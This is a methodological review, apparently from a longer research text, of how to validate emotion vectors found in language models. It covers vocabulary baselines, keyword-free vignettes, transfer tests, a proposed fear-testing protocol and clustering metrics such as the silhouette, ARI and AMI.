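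Hollowell also checked how often the peak lands on the vector's own emotion word. Of the 3,420 top documents (20 for each vector), only 148 contained that word, and the peak landed on it in 9 of them, or 6.1%. That is well above chance. The top-scoring documents average about 1,150 tokens, so if the word appears once, a randomly placed peak would hit it in about one document in a thousand. But if the vectors were simple keyword detectors, the peak should have landed on the word far more often than 6.1% of the time. The low rate is a good reason not to treat the peak token as the location of the emotion, but it doesn't imply that the vector ignores emotion.

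Tigges and colleagues found in 2023 that language models partly summarise the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks and names, so some of the uninformative peaks could be places where the model stores a summary. Hollowell suggests removing the emotion directions only at those positions and checking whether the scores for the rest of the passage change. Nobody has reported doing this on Gemma.

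The bigger problem is that passages often don't distinguish one name from another. Hollowell took sixteen vectors for fear-related words and collected the top 20 text windows for each. The 320 windows had only 72 distinct peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 windows. Hollowell compares the whole family, at these extremes, to a single detector for racing hearts. Eight of ten joy vectors scored highest on the same digit in the same chat. Passages like these could justify calling a vector "something to do with fear", but not choosing "frightened" over "scared", or fear over its bodily signs.

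Printing only selected examples makes the evidence look cleaner than it is. While choosing examples to print, Hollowell noticed that most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. Many peaks fell on contractions such as "didn't", and a patent for a combustion engine ranked near the top for both. A random sample of passages with high, middling and low scores would be more informative than the best few because it would also show how often the vector responds to text that doesn't fit its label.

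Top-scoring passages are more useful for rejecting a name than for confirming it. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of fifteen emotions a character had, including emotions the character was hiding. On held-out dialogues with hidden emotions, it was right 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. That accuracy alone would have suggested that the classifier detected hidden emotion. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little discernible emotional content, and its scores were very low. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data, and they did not treat it as a measure of hidden emotion.

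### Descriptions written by another model

When there are thousands of patterns to name, researchers often use a language model to describe them. Its descriptions can't be better than the evidence it receives. If that evidence is a list of promoted tokens or top passages, the descriptions will have the same problems as the list, even if they read fluently.

Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, compared such descriptions with what the patterns do. They worked with features from sparse autoencoders in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A language model looked at the 25 tokens each feature promoted most and rated from 1 to 10 how purely they matched an emotion. The researchers then steered with the feature and had a panel of five language models classify the resulting text. (One of the five was the model that had done the rating.)

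One Llama feature that promoted "comedy" and "comedian" was rated 10 out of 10, but steering with it produced embarrassment rather than amusement in two of three texts. Another top-rated feature, with tokens related to beauty, produced awe. A feature that promoted "atmospheric", "feeling" and "impact" was rated only 7 and produced awe in all three runs. The samples are small, at two to seven runs per test, but they show that a perfect rating doesn't guarantee the expected behaviour.

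The same study found features that tracked a scene more than an emotion. The researchers had picked each feature because it was the most active on passages about a particular emotion. The "boredom" feature promoted the words "wait" and "patience", the "excitement" feature promoted "festival" and "camping", and the "confusion" feature promoted "street" and "sidewalk".

The model judges were also biased toward labeling incoherent text as "confusion". When the researchers steered with a randomly chosen feature, the panel gave that label to six of seven outputs. The feature had nothing to do with confusion and had only made the text incoherent. Without this control, any feature that made the model's output incoherent could have entered the catalogue as a confusion feature.

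A description deserves more trust if it predicts something new. For example, a second judge who sees only the description, not the tokens or passages behind it, could try to guess which new passages will score high. A fair test would give the same judge rival descriptions, such as "fear", "danger" and "racing heart", and compare how well each predicts the scores.

### Running the pipeline without running the model

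These checks all examine what a finished vector produces. One can also test how much of the result the vocabulary alone explains.

A model looks up each token in its embedding table before its first layer runs. The table is static, so "bank" gets the same numbers whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. Hollowell built a second set of emotion vectors from this table alone, using the same stories, averaging, subtraction and clean-up procedure as before. Since no layer runs, these vectors can't reflect word order, negation or context. They depend only on which tokens the stories contain and how often.

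Hollowell compared the two sets by finding the main axes of variation in each and checking how well they matched human ratings of 45 emotion words. The first axis should track valence, and the second should track arousal. Hollowell later repeated the comparison for all six Gemma models.

| Correlation with human ratings | Embedding table | Two-thirds of the way through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, six models | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
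| Arousal, six models | 0.13 to 0.18 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| Valence, 27B base only | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Arousal, 27B base only | 0.18 | 0.67 |

A lookup table therefore reproduces much of the valence result but almost none of the arousal result, where none of its six correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the 27B base model, its vectors for "afraid" and "scared" also point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96.

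Finding valence in the layout of emotion vectors shouldn't be surprising, since Hollis and Westbury found in 2016 that it is one of the main dimensions of word vectors learned from text alone. Sofroniew and colleagues presented the layout of their vectors as a sanity check, and wrote that a simple embedding model applied to their stories, or even to the emotion words themselves, might show similar structure. Citing the layout as evidence that a model has learned what emotions are would be a mistake.

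A weak baseline makes the model look better, so the details of the baseline matter. Zhang and Zhong reported in 2025 that emotion classifiers perform at chance on the embedding table. But as Hollowell points out, they used only the last token of each text, and one token carries little information about a paragraph. Averaging over the whole story recovers the signal. The baseline also depends on cleaning. Without it, the table's valence correlation falls to between 0.03 and 0.07 in the 2B and 9B models, and to 0.38 in the 27B models.

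### Why 23% and 52% don't subtract

For the 27B base model, squaring the correlations gives the embedding table 0.479² = 0.23 of the variation in human valence ratings and the analysis layer 0.720² = 0.52. These figures do not establish that vocabulary supplies 23 of the 52 points and the model's layers supply the other 29.

That doesn't follow, because the two axes may get different emotions right. What matters is how strongly the emotions' positions on one axis correlate with their positions on the other, a number nobody has published. Call it *c*. If *t* is the table's correlation with the ratings and *l* is the layer's, the two axes together account for

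$$R^2 = \frac{t^2 + l^2 - 2\,t\,l\,c}{1 - c^2}$$

If *c* is about 0.67, *R*² is 0.52, the same as for the layer alone. The table then explains nothing that the layer doesn't, and the overlap is 23 of the 52 points. If *c* is 0.30, *R*² rises to 0.59, so the table explains about 8 points that the layer misses, and the overlap is only about 15. Both values of *c* are compatible with the published correlations.

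Hollowell proposes measuring the angle between the valence direction in the table and the one in later layers, which is possible because they share the same coordinates. Even a complete overlap wouldn't show that the later layers got valence from the table, since they could have rebuilt it from context. To test whether the later direction depends on the earlier one, researchers would have to alter activity along the table's direction and see what changes in later layers, with controls for general disruption.

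A lookup table could produce a valence correlation near 0.5 for stories like these. A correlation of 0.72 suggests that the layers contribute something, and the rise in the arousal correlation from 0.18 to 0.67 is the clearest sign that they do, but neither result shows that this contribution is about emotion. Hollowell raises the possibility that valence is in the words while arousal is in the situation, and says the present tests can't settle it.

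### Mapping emotions from one model to another

The three sizes of Gemma 2 use vectors of different lengths (2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 numbers), so their "afraid" vectors can't be compared directly. Hollowell instead learned a translation between them. Using about 137 of the 171 emotions, the method finds the rotation and single change of scale that best map one model's vectors onto the other model's vectors for the same emotions. It then applies that rotation to the remaining emotions. A translation succeeds if the nearest of the second model's 171 vectors belongs to the right emotion. The success rate is called top-1 retrieval, and guessing would succeed about 0.6% of the time.

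The rotation can't adjust any emotion separately, so it can only work if both models arrange their emotions in nearly the same way. When it mapped the smallest base model's vectors onto the largest's, all 171 landed nearest the vector for the same emotion. Across all fifteen pairs of models, only one emotion failed to match.

The same method also places every left-out emotion correctly when applied to vectors from the embedding tables, before any layer has run. All six models were given the same stories, so their vectors were averaged over the same words. This shared vocabulary could explain the agreement between models even if they don't converge on the same emotion concepts.

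Hollowell then made the task harder by using half of the 100 story topics for the first model and the other half for the second. Retrieval fell but was still very high, between 0.87 and 0.92. For comparison, Hollowell tried a bag of words, which represents each emotion by the words in its stories, ignores their order, and uses no language model or learned rotation. It scored 0.877 in one direction and 0.883 in the other, matching about 150 of the 171 emotions, and the scores didn't change when Hollowell removed the single-word emotion names.

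Claude's vocabulary for "afraid" is distinctive enough that counting words can match "afraid" stories about one set of topics to "afraid" stories about another. The Gemma models may also share concepts of emotion, but this test can't show whether they do. The evidence is also limited because the test used only one split of the topics, and Claude wrote the stories in both halves. A stricter test would give one model stories by human authors and the other model stories by Claude.

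### What a ban on emotion words leaves behind

Anthropic's ban on emotion words only partly solves this problem, because it removes "afraid" from the stories but leaves "trembling" and "pounding". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests how much these remaining words matter by following a similar protocol with twelve emotions and then averaging static word vectors over each story.

These averages separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on topics held out from the analysis. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen story about the emotion scores higher than a randomly chosen story about something else, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the averages to pick one emotion out of twelve gave the right answer 41% to 51% of the time, against 11.2% for always choosing the most common one. In a test on comments, dropping every comment with an emotion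 word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01, to between 0.78 and 0.81.

The paper concludes that this kind of decoding doesn't show that a model represents emotion concepts in any stronger sense than a lexicon does. That is right about the decoding evidence, but it isn't evidence that models lack emotion concepts. A model that understood fear would also associate it with trembling, so we would expect a strong vocabulary baseline whether or not the model understands fear. If a vector only matches that baseline, researchers need a harder test to distinguish emotion concepts from word associations.

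Good tests change the meaning while keeping the words nearly constant. Anthropic did this by changing a single digit in a Tylenol dose. Negation can serve the same purpose. Sofroniew and colleagues compared a user who reports feeling an emotion with one who reports not feeling it. In early layers, the matching vector was active at the emotion word in both cases. By the late layers, its activity had dropped to nearly zero for the negated version and stayed high for the other. An average over the words would barely change when "not" is added, so it couldn't easily produce this result. The result is better evidence for the name than any number of tokens the vector promotes, although it would also fit a vector that encodes the meaning of the word "afraid" but doesn't respond to frightened people who never use it.

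### Control tasks and hunger

A readout can also find almost anything if it has enough freedom. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (John Hewitt and Percy Liang, 2019) proposes a check. Suppose a classifier can tell from a model's activity whether a word is a noun or a verb. The model may represent this distinction, or the classifier may have memorised which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then train an identical classifier to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so the classifier can only succeed by memorising. Selectivity is the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the random one. They found that some popular classifiers did well on both, which made their success on the real task much less informative.

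Memorisation is less of a risk for emotion vectors, which are averages, than for trained classifiers like Anthropic's hidden-emotion probe. Hewitt and Liang's control can still be adapted to emotion vectors. Shuffling the emotion labels among the stories would be too easy a control, because groups of random stories have almost nothing in common and their vectors would shrink toward zero. A closer equivalent would give each group something consistent but arbitrary. Researchers could invent 171 labels, attach a random list of ordinary words to each, and have a model write stories using those words. If vectors for these meaningless labels separate new stories as well as the emotion vectors do, then good separation is weak evidence that the vectors capture emotion.

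Real concepts other than emotions make a more informative comparison. Sofroniew and colleagues mention hunger, fatigue and physical soreness as examples, and they don't claim that emotions are represented more strongly. Some evidence already suggests that other concepts work about as well. Hollowell describes a 2026 study by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg that used a similar method to extract a direction for pain from each of 25 models. In every model, the direction separated painful sentences from matched controls, with AUCs of 0.87 to 1.00.

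If a "hungry" vector also promotes the right words, finds the right passages and transfers between models, then passing those checks shows that the recipe can find a theme in text, but it can't support a claim specific to emotion. The "afraid" vector would be no less real. Comparing the two vectors would also test discriminant validity, since the fear vector should respond more strongly than the hunger vector to frightened characters and less strongly to hungry ones.

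The most useful comparisons would share fear's outward signs. Physical exertion is an obvious candidate, because Gemma's fear vectors often peaked on racing hearts. A runner at the end of a race has a pounding heart, short breath and shaking legs, but usually isn't afraid. If the "afraid" vector scores as high on the runner as on someone hiding from a burglar, its name is wrong. The stories should use the same 100 premises as far as possible, and researchers should subtract the same 171-emotion average, because changing either would change the vectors for reasons unrelated to hunger or running.

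### The minimum to report

A paper that names a vector after an emotion should report at least these baselines next to its main results:

- **Embedding-table vectors** from the same stories, with the same averaging, both before and after cleaning. These belong beside any claim about how emotions are laid out or how they correlate with human ratings.
- **A bag of words** for any claim about classifying texts or matching emotions between models, on held-out topics and with emotion words and their synonyms removed.
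- **Random directions** put through the same token lists, passage searches and model judges as the emotion vectors.
- **An arbitrary-label control** for any readout that involves training a classifier.
- **Several non-emotion concepts**, including at least one bodily state that shares the emotion's physical signs.

The paper should also report the difference between the vector's score and each baseline's, with a margin of error, because two scores can look further apart than they are. If both scores use the same emotions, researchers should resample them for both scores together. When Hollowell did this for comparisons between small and large models, the standard errors shrank to about a quarter of what the usual formula gave. With only 45 rated emotions, a reduction that large can determine whether there is enough evidence that a vector outperforms the word list.

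## Re-identifying the emotion without emotion words

If a vector encodes fear, its score should rise when a text describes a frightened person, even if the text never uses a word for fear. A text that conveys an emotion through situation and behaviour alone is called a keyword-free stimulus. One example in *Whether, Not Which* conveys grief by describing a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched, the coffee cold, and a man's photo and a small urn across from a woman's seat.

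### Four routes for an emotion word

Emotion words can enter an experiment through the text used to derive the vector, the text used to test it, the instruction that produced either text, or the question the model is answering when researchers measure its activations. Removing them from only one of these places can leave them in the others.

A test text can describe a burglar on the stairs without using any word for fear. But if the researcher then asks the model which emotion the character feels and takes the reading just before the answer, a vector that encodes only the word "fear" could still score high, because the model is already preparing to write that word.

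Removing emotion words from only the extraction text doesn't work either. The stories that Sofroniew and colleagues used leave out the emotion word, but the instruction to the writing model contained it. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), which extracts vectors for 48 emotions, is stricter and discards any text that names the emotion, but its instructions still specify which emotion to convey. The resulting vector may encode whatever the writing model tends to produce when asked for "afraid". New test stories written from the same instruction would share those habits, so a high score on them would be weak evidence that the vector represents the emotion.

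Researchers can avoid telling a writer which emotion to express by using texts that people wrote for their own reasons. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built eight emotion directions from 7,417 labelled Reddit comments in the GoEmotions dataset. But people writing freely often name their feelings, so emotion words still appear in the text used to extract the directions.

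### Anthropic's scenarios and templates

Sofroniew and colleagues tested their vectors on twelve short user messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In the "sad" message, the user's dog died that morning after fourteen years. In the "proud" one, a son who struggled with learning disabilities has graduated top of his class. They took readings at the colon just before the model's reply, and the vectors generally matched their intended messages.

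This result is encouraging, but the test is small. Each emotion has only one message, so topic and emotion can't be separated. A list of words associated with sadness would probably also pick out the message about the dead dog. Some messages also contain feeling words. The "loving" message uses "grateful", and the "guilty" one ends with the user feeling terrible.

The model wasn't answering a question about emotion, which rules out one alternative explanation, but it was about to reply. All twelve messages raised the "loving" score, which the researchers attribute to the model's tendency to respond with empathy. At the colon, the vectors may therefore partly be picking up the wording of a sympathetic reply rather than the emotion in the message.

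The researchers' templates control wording much better. In one, a user reports taking some amount of Tylenol for back pain, and only the number changes. The version with 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams is a harder test because the user's cheerful wording suggests no terror at either dose. Early layers showed no clear difference at the digit, and the higher "terrified" score for the overdose appeared only in later layers.

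Another template describes a ten-year marriage that has lately been either "hard" or "good", then continues with the same sentences about an anniversary party. In late layers, the "happy" score stayed higher after "good", even on the identical words. A vector that only added up the connotations of individual words could not produce this difference.

The negation test instead keeps the emotion word and removes the feeling, and late-layer scores in that test fell to nearly zero. A vector for fear has to pass both kinds of test. It should respond to fear even when the word is absent, but not to the word alone.

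### Keeman's vignettes

Keeman's *Whether, Not Which*, published in March 2026, tests whether models can identify emotions without emotion words. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short vignettes with no emotion words, covering eight emotions such as grief, rage and terror. Each emotion had twelve vignettes, four on each of three topics. The study also used 96 neutral texts on the same topics and 80 keyword-rich texts from crowd-enVENT, a collection of descriptions by members of the public. Keeman trained classifiers on the activity of six models, so the study tests whether that activity contains information about emotion, not whether a particular emotion vector captures it.

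The table gives AUC scores, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Model | Emotional or neutral, no keywords | Which of eight, with keywords | Which of eight, no keywords | Trained with keywords, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, tuned | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 |
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 |
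| Gemma 9B, tuned | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 |

The classifiers could tell emotional vignettes from neutral ones almost perfectly within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. They were 1 to 7% worse at telling the eight emotions apart without keywords, with the largest drops in the smallest models. Classifiers trained on keyword-rich texts did worse still when tested on the vignettes, so they had probably learned to rely partly on the words. Training on the vignettes and testing on keyword-rich texts worked better in every model, with scores of 0.924 to 0.961.

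Emotional vignettes tend to be more vivid than neutral ones, so Keeman also wrote 24 vivid descriptions of things like watchmaking and tidal flats. In the one model tested, the classifier put their average probability of being emotional at only 0.04, which rules out vividness as the explanation. But these descriptions also lacked danger, urgency and human stakes, and the classifier could have been detecting any of those.

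Keeman concludes that models have two separate mechanisms, one that detects emotional significance and another that identifies the emotion. But detecting significance is a much easier task, with two categories of 96 examples each, while identifying the emotion involves eight categories of twelve examples each. A single mechanism could do better on the easier task, and in earlier layers.

The main causal evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy activity from a model's run on one text into its run on another and see how the answer changes. Keeman copied activity from keyword-rich texts into runs on keyword-free vignettes. At the best layer, this succeeded for six or seven of the eight pairs with the same emotion, and for all 17 pairs with different emotions, such as rage copied into grief. Keeman concludes that the patch transfers emotional salience, a general signal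 that something emotional is happening, and that the model then identifies the specific emotion from the vignette.

This interpretation conflicts with the paper's definition of success, which is a shift in the model's answer toward the emotion of the *source* text. By that definition, patching from a rage text into a grief vignette succeeded when the model's answer shifted toward "rage", as it would if the patch carried the specific emotion. Pairs with the same emotion might succeed less often only because the model already favoured the right answer. If Keeman instead counted correct answers about the vignette, the salience interpretation could be right. Reporting how often the model answered "rage", "grief" or something else after patching would show which interpretation is right.

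The study has other limits:

- Keeman wrote all the vignettes, and no panel of readers checked which emotions they convey.
- The keyword check used lists of about 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions. It can't detect telling words like "urn", so the vignettes are free of emotion words but not of revealing vocabulary.
- Keeman used ordinary five-fold cross-validation, so a classifier tested on one vignette about bereavement had usually trained on others. Holding out whole topics would be a harder test.
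- With four vignettes per topic, a separate test of whether emotions cluster across topics had only about a 20% to 40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed. None of its 48 comparisons was significant after correction.
- The prompt asked the model to identify an emotion and included two worked examples, labelled "joy" and "sadness". The model attended heavily to those two labels where Keeman took the readings. Removing the examples made little difference in the one model tested, but Keeman doesn't report a control that also removed the question.

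The results are strong evidence that models can detect emotional situations without explicit emotion words, but weaker evidence that they represent each emotion separately when nobody has asked about emotion.

### What AIPsy-Affect adds

In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026) released a larger set of 480 texts to deal with some of these problems. It has 192 keyword-free vignettes, 24 for each of the eight emotions, spread over six kinds of situation such as financial betrayal and medical failure. Each of these is paired with a neutral version that has the same characters, objects and setting. Another 48 vignettes are less intense, and 48 are vivid but unemotional.

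In one rage vignette, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawals. In the neutral version, the brother co-signed the account and the balance has grown. The two texts are 82 and 81 words long. This comparison is much better controlled than one between an emotional story and an unrelated neutral one.

The paired texts still differ in vocabulary. VADER, a word-list tool that scores how positive or negative a text is, gave the two groups significantly different scores. The strongly positive or negative words in these texts included "death", "died" and "wrong", though none named an emotion. A researcher who finds that a vector separates the pairs should therefore run a vocabulary-only baseline on the same texts.

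Keeman also tried a neural classifier trained to recognise emotions in Reddit comments. On average, it gave the intense vignettes a 0.44 probability of being emotional, compared with 0.29 for the milder ones and 0.24 for the neutral partners. But it identified the intended emotion only 5.2% of the time, below the 14.3% expected from guessing, and its answers were heavily skewed toward "disgust". It was right 82.5% of the time on keyword-rich texts.

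Keeman takes this as confirmation that the vocabulary doesn't give the emotion away. It could also mean that some vignettes don't clearly convey the intended emotion. The father in the rage vignette picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again, which could be a sign of anger, shock or dread. Distinguishing between these explanations requires human ratings, and AIPsy-Affect has none because Keeman again wrote and judged everything alone.

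The paper also lists Anthropic's stories among texts that mark the emotion in words, although the story prompt banned such words. AIPsy-Affect is useful for testing Anthropic's vectors mainly because its texts did not come from that prompt.

### Transfer across datasets and questions

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, tested whether emotion vectors from one kind of text work on another. They paired each text expressing a target emotion with a text expressing any other emotion, and recorded the difference in the model's activity at the last token. The vector is the direction along which these differences vary most. They then measured how often the text with the target emotion scored higher on this vector than the other text in a new pair, which would happen half the time by chance.

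One set of vectors came from texts that a language model wrote to put the reader in an emotional situation without using explicit emotion keywords. The table compares how well the fear vector from this set performed on other datasets with how well a fear vector made from each dataset itself performed.

| Test texts | Llama 8B, own vector | Llama 8B, transferred | Gemma 9B, own vector | Gemma 9B, transferred |
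|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event descriptions | 92.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Same descriptions, emotion words masked | 93.0% | 96.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Dialogues | 97.8% | 95.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweets | 72.5% | 77.5% | 76.5% | 76.5% |

The transferred vectors did about as well as each dataset's own vector, even though the latter had the advantage of being tested on reshuffled pairs of the texts that produced it. Masking the emotion words made little difference. All the figures are for whichever layer worked best, so they are somewhat optimistic.

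Masking mattered more when Maheswaran and Desarkar trained classifiers on a harder task, choosing among six emotions. Once they masked the words, the best accuracy for Llama 8B on the event descriptions fell from 82% to 75%. Transfer is also harder outside pairwise tests. According to *The BamNLP Emotion Hub* (2026), emotion classifiers tested on a different kind of English text score only 51% to 57% as high as a classifier trained on that text. Part of that gap may come from annotators applying the labels differently.

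The prompt also had a large effect on the results. On tweets, the six-way classifier for Llama 8B reached at most 57% when the model was given only the tweet. It reached 81% with a prompt asking which emotion the text expressed, but only 58% with a longer prompt that meant much the same thing.

Directions for other concepts also depend on the prompt's wording. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) used 36 combinations of prompt wordings to extract directions for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, while directions from the same wording but different texts were almost identical. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also found that adding a question about correctness changed the directions that separate true statements from false ones. Testing more texts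 doesn't remove this dependence, so researchers also need to vary the prompt.

### A protocol for fear

A test of an "afraid" vector should close all four routes at once. The researchers first fix the vector, the layer, the tokens they will average over and the pass mark, and nobody may change these after seeing the test texts.

People who know nothing about the vector then write the vignettes. They don't see the extraction stories or the passages that score highest. Their instructions describe events, such as "someone may still be in the house", and never name an emotion. Each writer turns one premise into four versions of equal length. For a woman who comes home to find her back door open, shortened versions might be:

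| Version | What happens |
|---|---|
| Fear | The hall light is on, though she left it off. A floorboard creaks overhead. She backs out, gripping her keys so they don't jingle. |
| Anger | Her brother-in-law is going through her late mother's jewellery again. She takes the box out of his hands and tells him to leave his key. |
| Disgust | The freezer died while she was away. Meat has leaked across the tiles, and something white is moving in it. She covers her nose with her sleeve. |
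| Neutral | The plumber is carrying his tools out. She signs his form and puts the kettle on. |

A separate group of readers chooses the emotion in each version from a list that includes "none of these", and rates the version's valence and arousal on a nine-point scale. The researchers keep a set only if at least 80% of readers choose the intended emotion and the fear, anger and disgust versions are within half a point of one another on both ratings. They should expect to discard many sets, since disgust often involves less arousal than fear. They also need many premises, so that no object or setting appears with only one emotion.

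The model then reads each vignette without being asked about emotion. To check that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, the researchers repeat this with several unrelated tasks, such as counting the sentences. They take the scores from the vignette's tokens, before the model starts preparing a reply.

Scores need a common scale. If *s*(*x*) is the vector's average score on text *x*, and *m* and *d* are the mean and standard deviation of its scores on a separate set of neutral texts, the standardised score is

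$$z(x) = \frac{s(x) - m}{d}$$

For each set *i*, the researchers calculate how far the fear version beats the other two:

$$D_i^{\text{anger}} = z(\text{fear}_i) - z(\text{anger}_i), \qquad D_i^{\text{disgust}} = z(\text{fear}_i) - z(\text{disgust}_i)$$

The vector passes if the 95% confidence intervals for both average differences lie entirely above a margin chosen beforehand, such as 0.5. The researchers should also standardise the "angry" and "disgusted" vectors in the same way, and use the same margin to check that "afraid" scores highest of the three on the fear versions.

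If the true difference is 0.8 and the differences in individual sets have a standard deviation of 1, the test needs about 90 sets for an 80% chance of clearing a margin of 0.5 in one comparison. AIPsy-Affect has 24 vignettes per emotion, and its rage and terror vignettes are not matched with each other.

If the vector fails, the researchers can ask the model in a separate run which emotion each character feels. Correct answers would suggest that the model can distinguish fear from anger but this vector doesn't capture the distinction. If the vector passes, it could still encode danger rather than fear, because only the frightened woman is under threat. To rule that out, the researchers need to test versions in which someone stays calm in the same danger.

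### How a pass can hide a failure

Comparing emotional texts with neutral ones could make a vector look excellent even if its scores don't separate fear from anger. Suppose an "afraid" vector gives the invented average scores below, and the scores in each group have a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fear | 3.0 |
| Anger | 2.9 |
| Disgust | 2.8 |
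| Neutral | 0.0 |

The vector separates the three emotional versions from the neutral one with an AUC of 0.98. It separates fear from anger with an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, and the average difference of 0.1 is far below the margin. "Upsetting" would be a better name for this vector than "afraid".

Averaging over many emotions can hide the same failure. Keeman's eight emotions form 28 pairs. If a classifier separated 27 of them perfectly and guessed at random between terror and rage, its average AUC would be (27 + 0.5) / 28 = 0.982. The tuned Llama 8B model scored 0.981 on the keyword-free vignettes. Even the best score, 0.989, is compatible with an AUC of only 0.69 for that pair. The models may not confuse terror with rage, but Keeman's averages can't rule it out.

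The same reasoning can also set a lower limit on how well a vector separates fear from anger. Maheswaran and Desarkar compared fear with five other emotions. If these appeared equally often, a vector that guessed at random between fear and anger but was always right on the other four would score (4 + 0.5) / 5 = 90%. The transferred fear vector for Llama 8B scored 96.5% on the masked descriptions, so it must have been right at least 82.5% of the time against anger, which is evidence that it distinguishes the two. On tweets it scored 77.5%, which it could have reached even if it had ranked every angry tweet above the fearful one.

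## Looking for the categories without supplying labels

Every test so far has started with a researcher's list of emotions. In clustering, researchers instead give an algorithm the model's activity without labels, let it form groups, and then check whether the groups correspond to emotions.

If fearful texts form their own group without anyone supplying emotion labels, that is good evidence that the category exists in the model and isn't just the researcher's. But some published results that look like such evidence come from data already sorted by emotion label.

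### Sorted before the clustering starts

Sofroniew and colleagues clustered their 171 emotion vectors after using the labels to reduce 205,200 stories to 171 averages. The algorithm received only the averages, so it could place "afraid" near "scared", but it couldn't split the "afraid" stories into different kinds of fear or reveal that they had little in common. Clustering emotion vectors shows how named categories relate to one another. Researchers have to cluster individual texts to find out whether the model's activity falls into those categories at all.

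Averaging also makes categories look more distinct than they are. Suppose that scores on "afraid" and "nervous" stories follow bell curves whose centres differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation. The best cutoff would sort just 54% of individual stories correctly. But averaging the scores of 1,200 independent stories per emotion shrinks the random variation by a factor of √1,200, or about 35, so the two averages would be almost five standard errors apart and would appear as clearly separate points on a map.

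### How to score a grouping

The usual clustering algorithm is k-means. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm starts from *k* random points. It assigns each vector to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Different random starts, or seeds, can lead to different clusters. K-means also returns *k* clusters even when the data have no natural groups, so researchers need other measures to judge the result.

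Suppose a network's activity on each of six texts is a single number. Two fear texts are at 0 and 1, two sadness texts at 3 and 4, and two joy texts at 10 and 11. With *k* = 3, k-means groups the texts exactly by emotion. With *k* = 2, it puts fear and sadness together and joy on its own, so it separates only negative from positive emotions.

The silhouette measures how well separated the clusters are, without using labels. For each text, *a* is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster:

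$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means the text is well inside its cluster, and a score near 0 means it is on a border. With two clusters, the fear text at 0 has *a* = 2.67 and *b* = 10.5, so it scores 0.75. The average over all six texts is 0.77 for two clusters and 0.72 for three. Choosing by silhouette therefore gives two clusters, even though fear and sadness form distinct pairs. Joy is so far from both that the gap between fear and sadness has little effect on the score.

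The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, compares two groupings of the same items, such as clusters and human labels, or two runs of k-means. It counts pairs of items:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{M - E}$$

*S* is the number of pairs that both groupings keep together, and *E* is the number expected by chance for groups of these sizes. *M* is the number of pairs a grouping keeps together, averaged over the two groupings. Identical groupings score 1, and chance agreement scores about 0.

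Six texts make 15 pairs. Of these, 6 + 1 = 7 pairs share a cluster (negative or positive), 3 share an emotion label, and all 3 of those also share a cluster. So *S* = 3, *E* = 7 × 3 / 15 = 1.4, and *M* = (7 + 3) / 2 = 5, which gives an ARI of 1.6 / 3.6 = 0.44.

The clusters don't distinguish fear from sadness at all, although a score of 0.44 could look like partial success at recovering three emotions. The score for this failure also varies. It would be 0.17 with three clusters, one containing the joy texts and each of the others containing one fear text and one sadness text.

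Adjusted mutual information, or AMI, measures how much knowing a text's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. If *I* is that reduction, *E* is the reduction expected by chance, and *H* is the uncertainty in each grouping on its own, then in its common form

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H_{\text{clusters}} + H_{\text{labels}}) - E}$$

For the negative and positive clusters, this is (0.64 − 0.27) / (0.87 − 0.27) = 0.62. AMI and ARI are on different scales, so 0.62 on one can't be compared with 0.44 on the other. Neither score shows which emotions share a cluster, so a paper that reports one should also report how each label is spread over the clusters.

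### Ten families of emotion vectors

With *k* = 10, Sofroniew and colleagues got clusters that are easy to interpret. One contains joy, excitement and elation, another contains sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third contains anger, hostility and frustration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the clusters.

Hollowell repeated this on Gemma 2 27B and also got recognisable families, including 29 emotions under "Fear and Overwhelm", 24 under "Exuberant Joy" and 17 under "Hostile Anger". But the boundaries depended on the random seed. Across 50 seeds, the average ARI between pairs of runs was 0.69, and the lowest was 0.47. Hollowell later tested six Gemma 2 models, and the average ARI between runs on the same model was only 0.66 to 0.72. The ARI between different models ranged from 0.53 to 0.81, so changing the model made little more difference than changing the seed.

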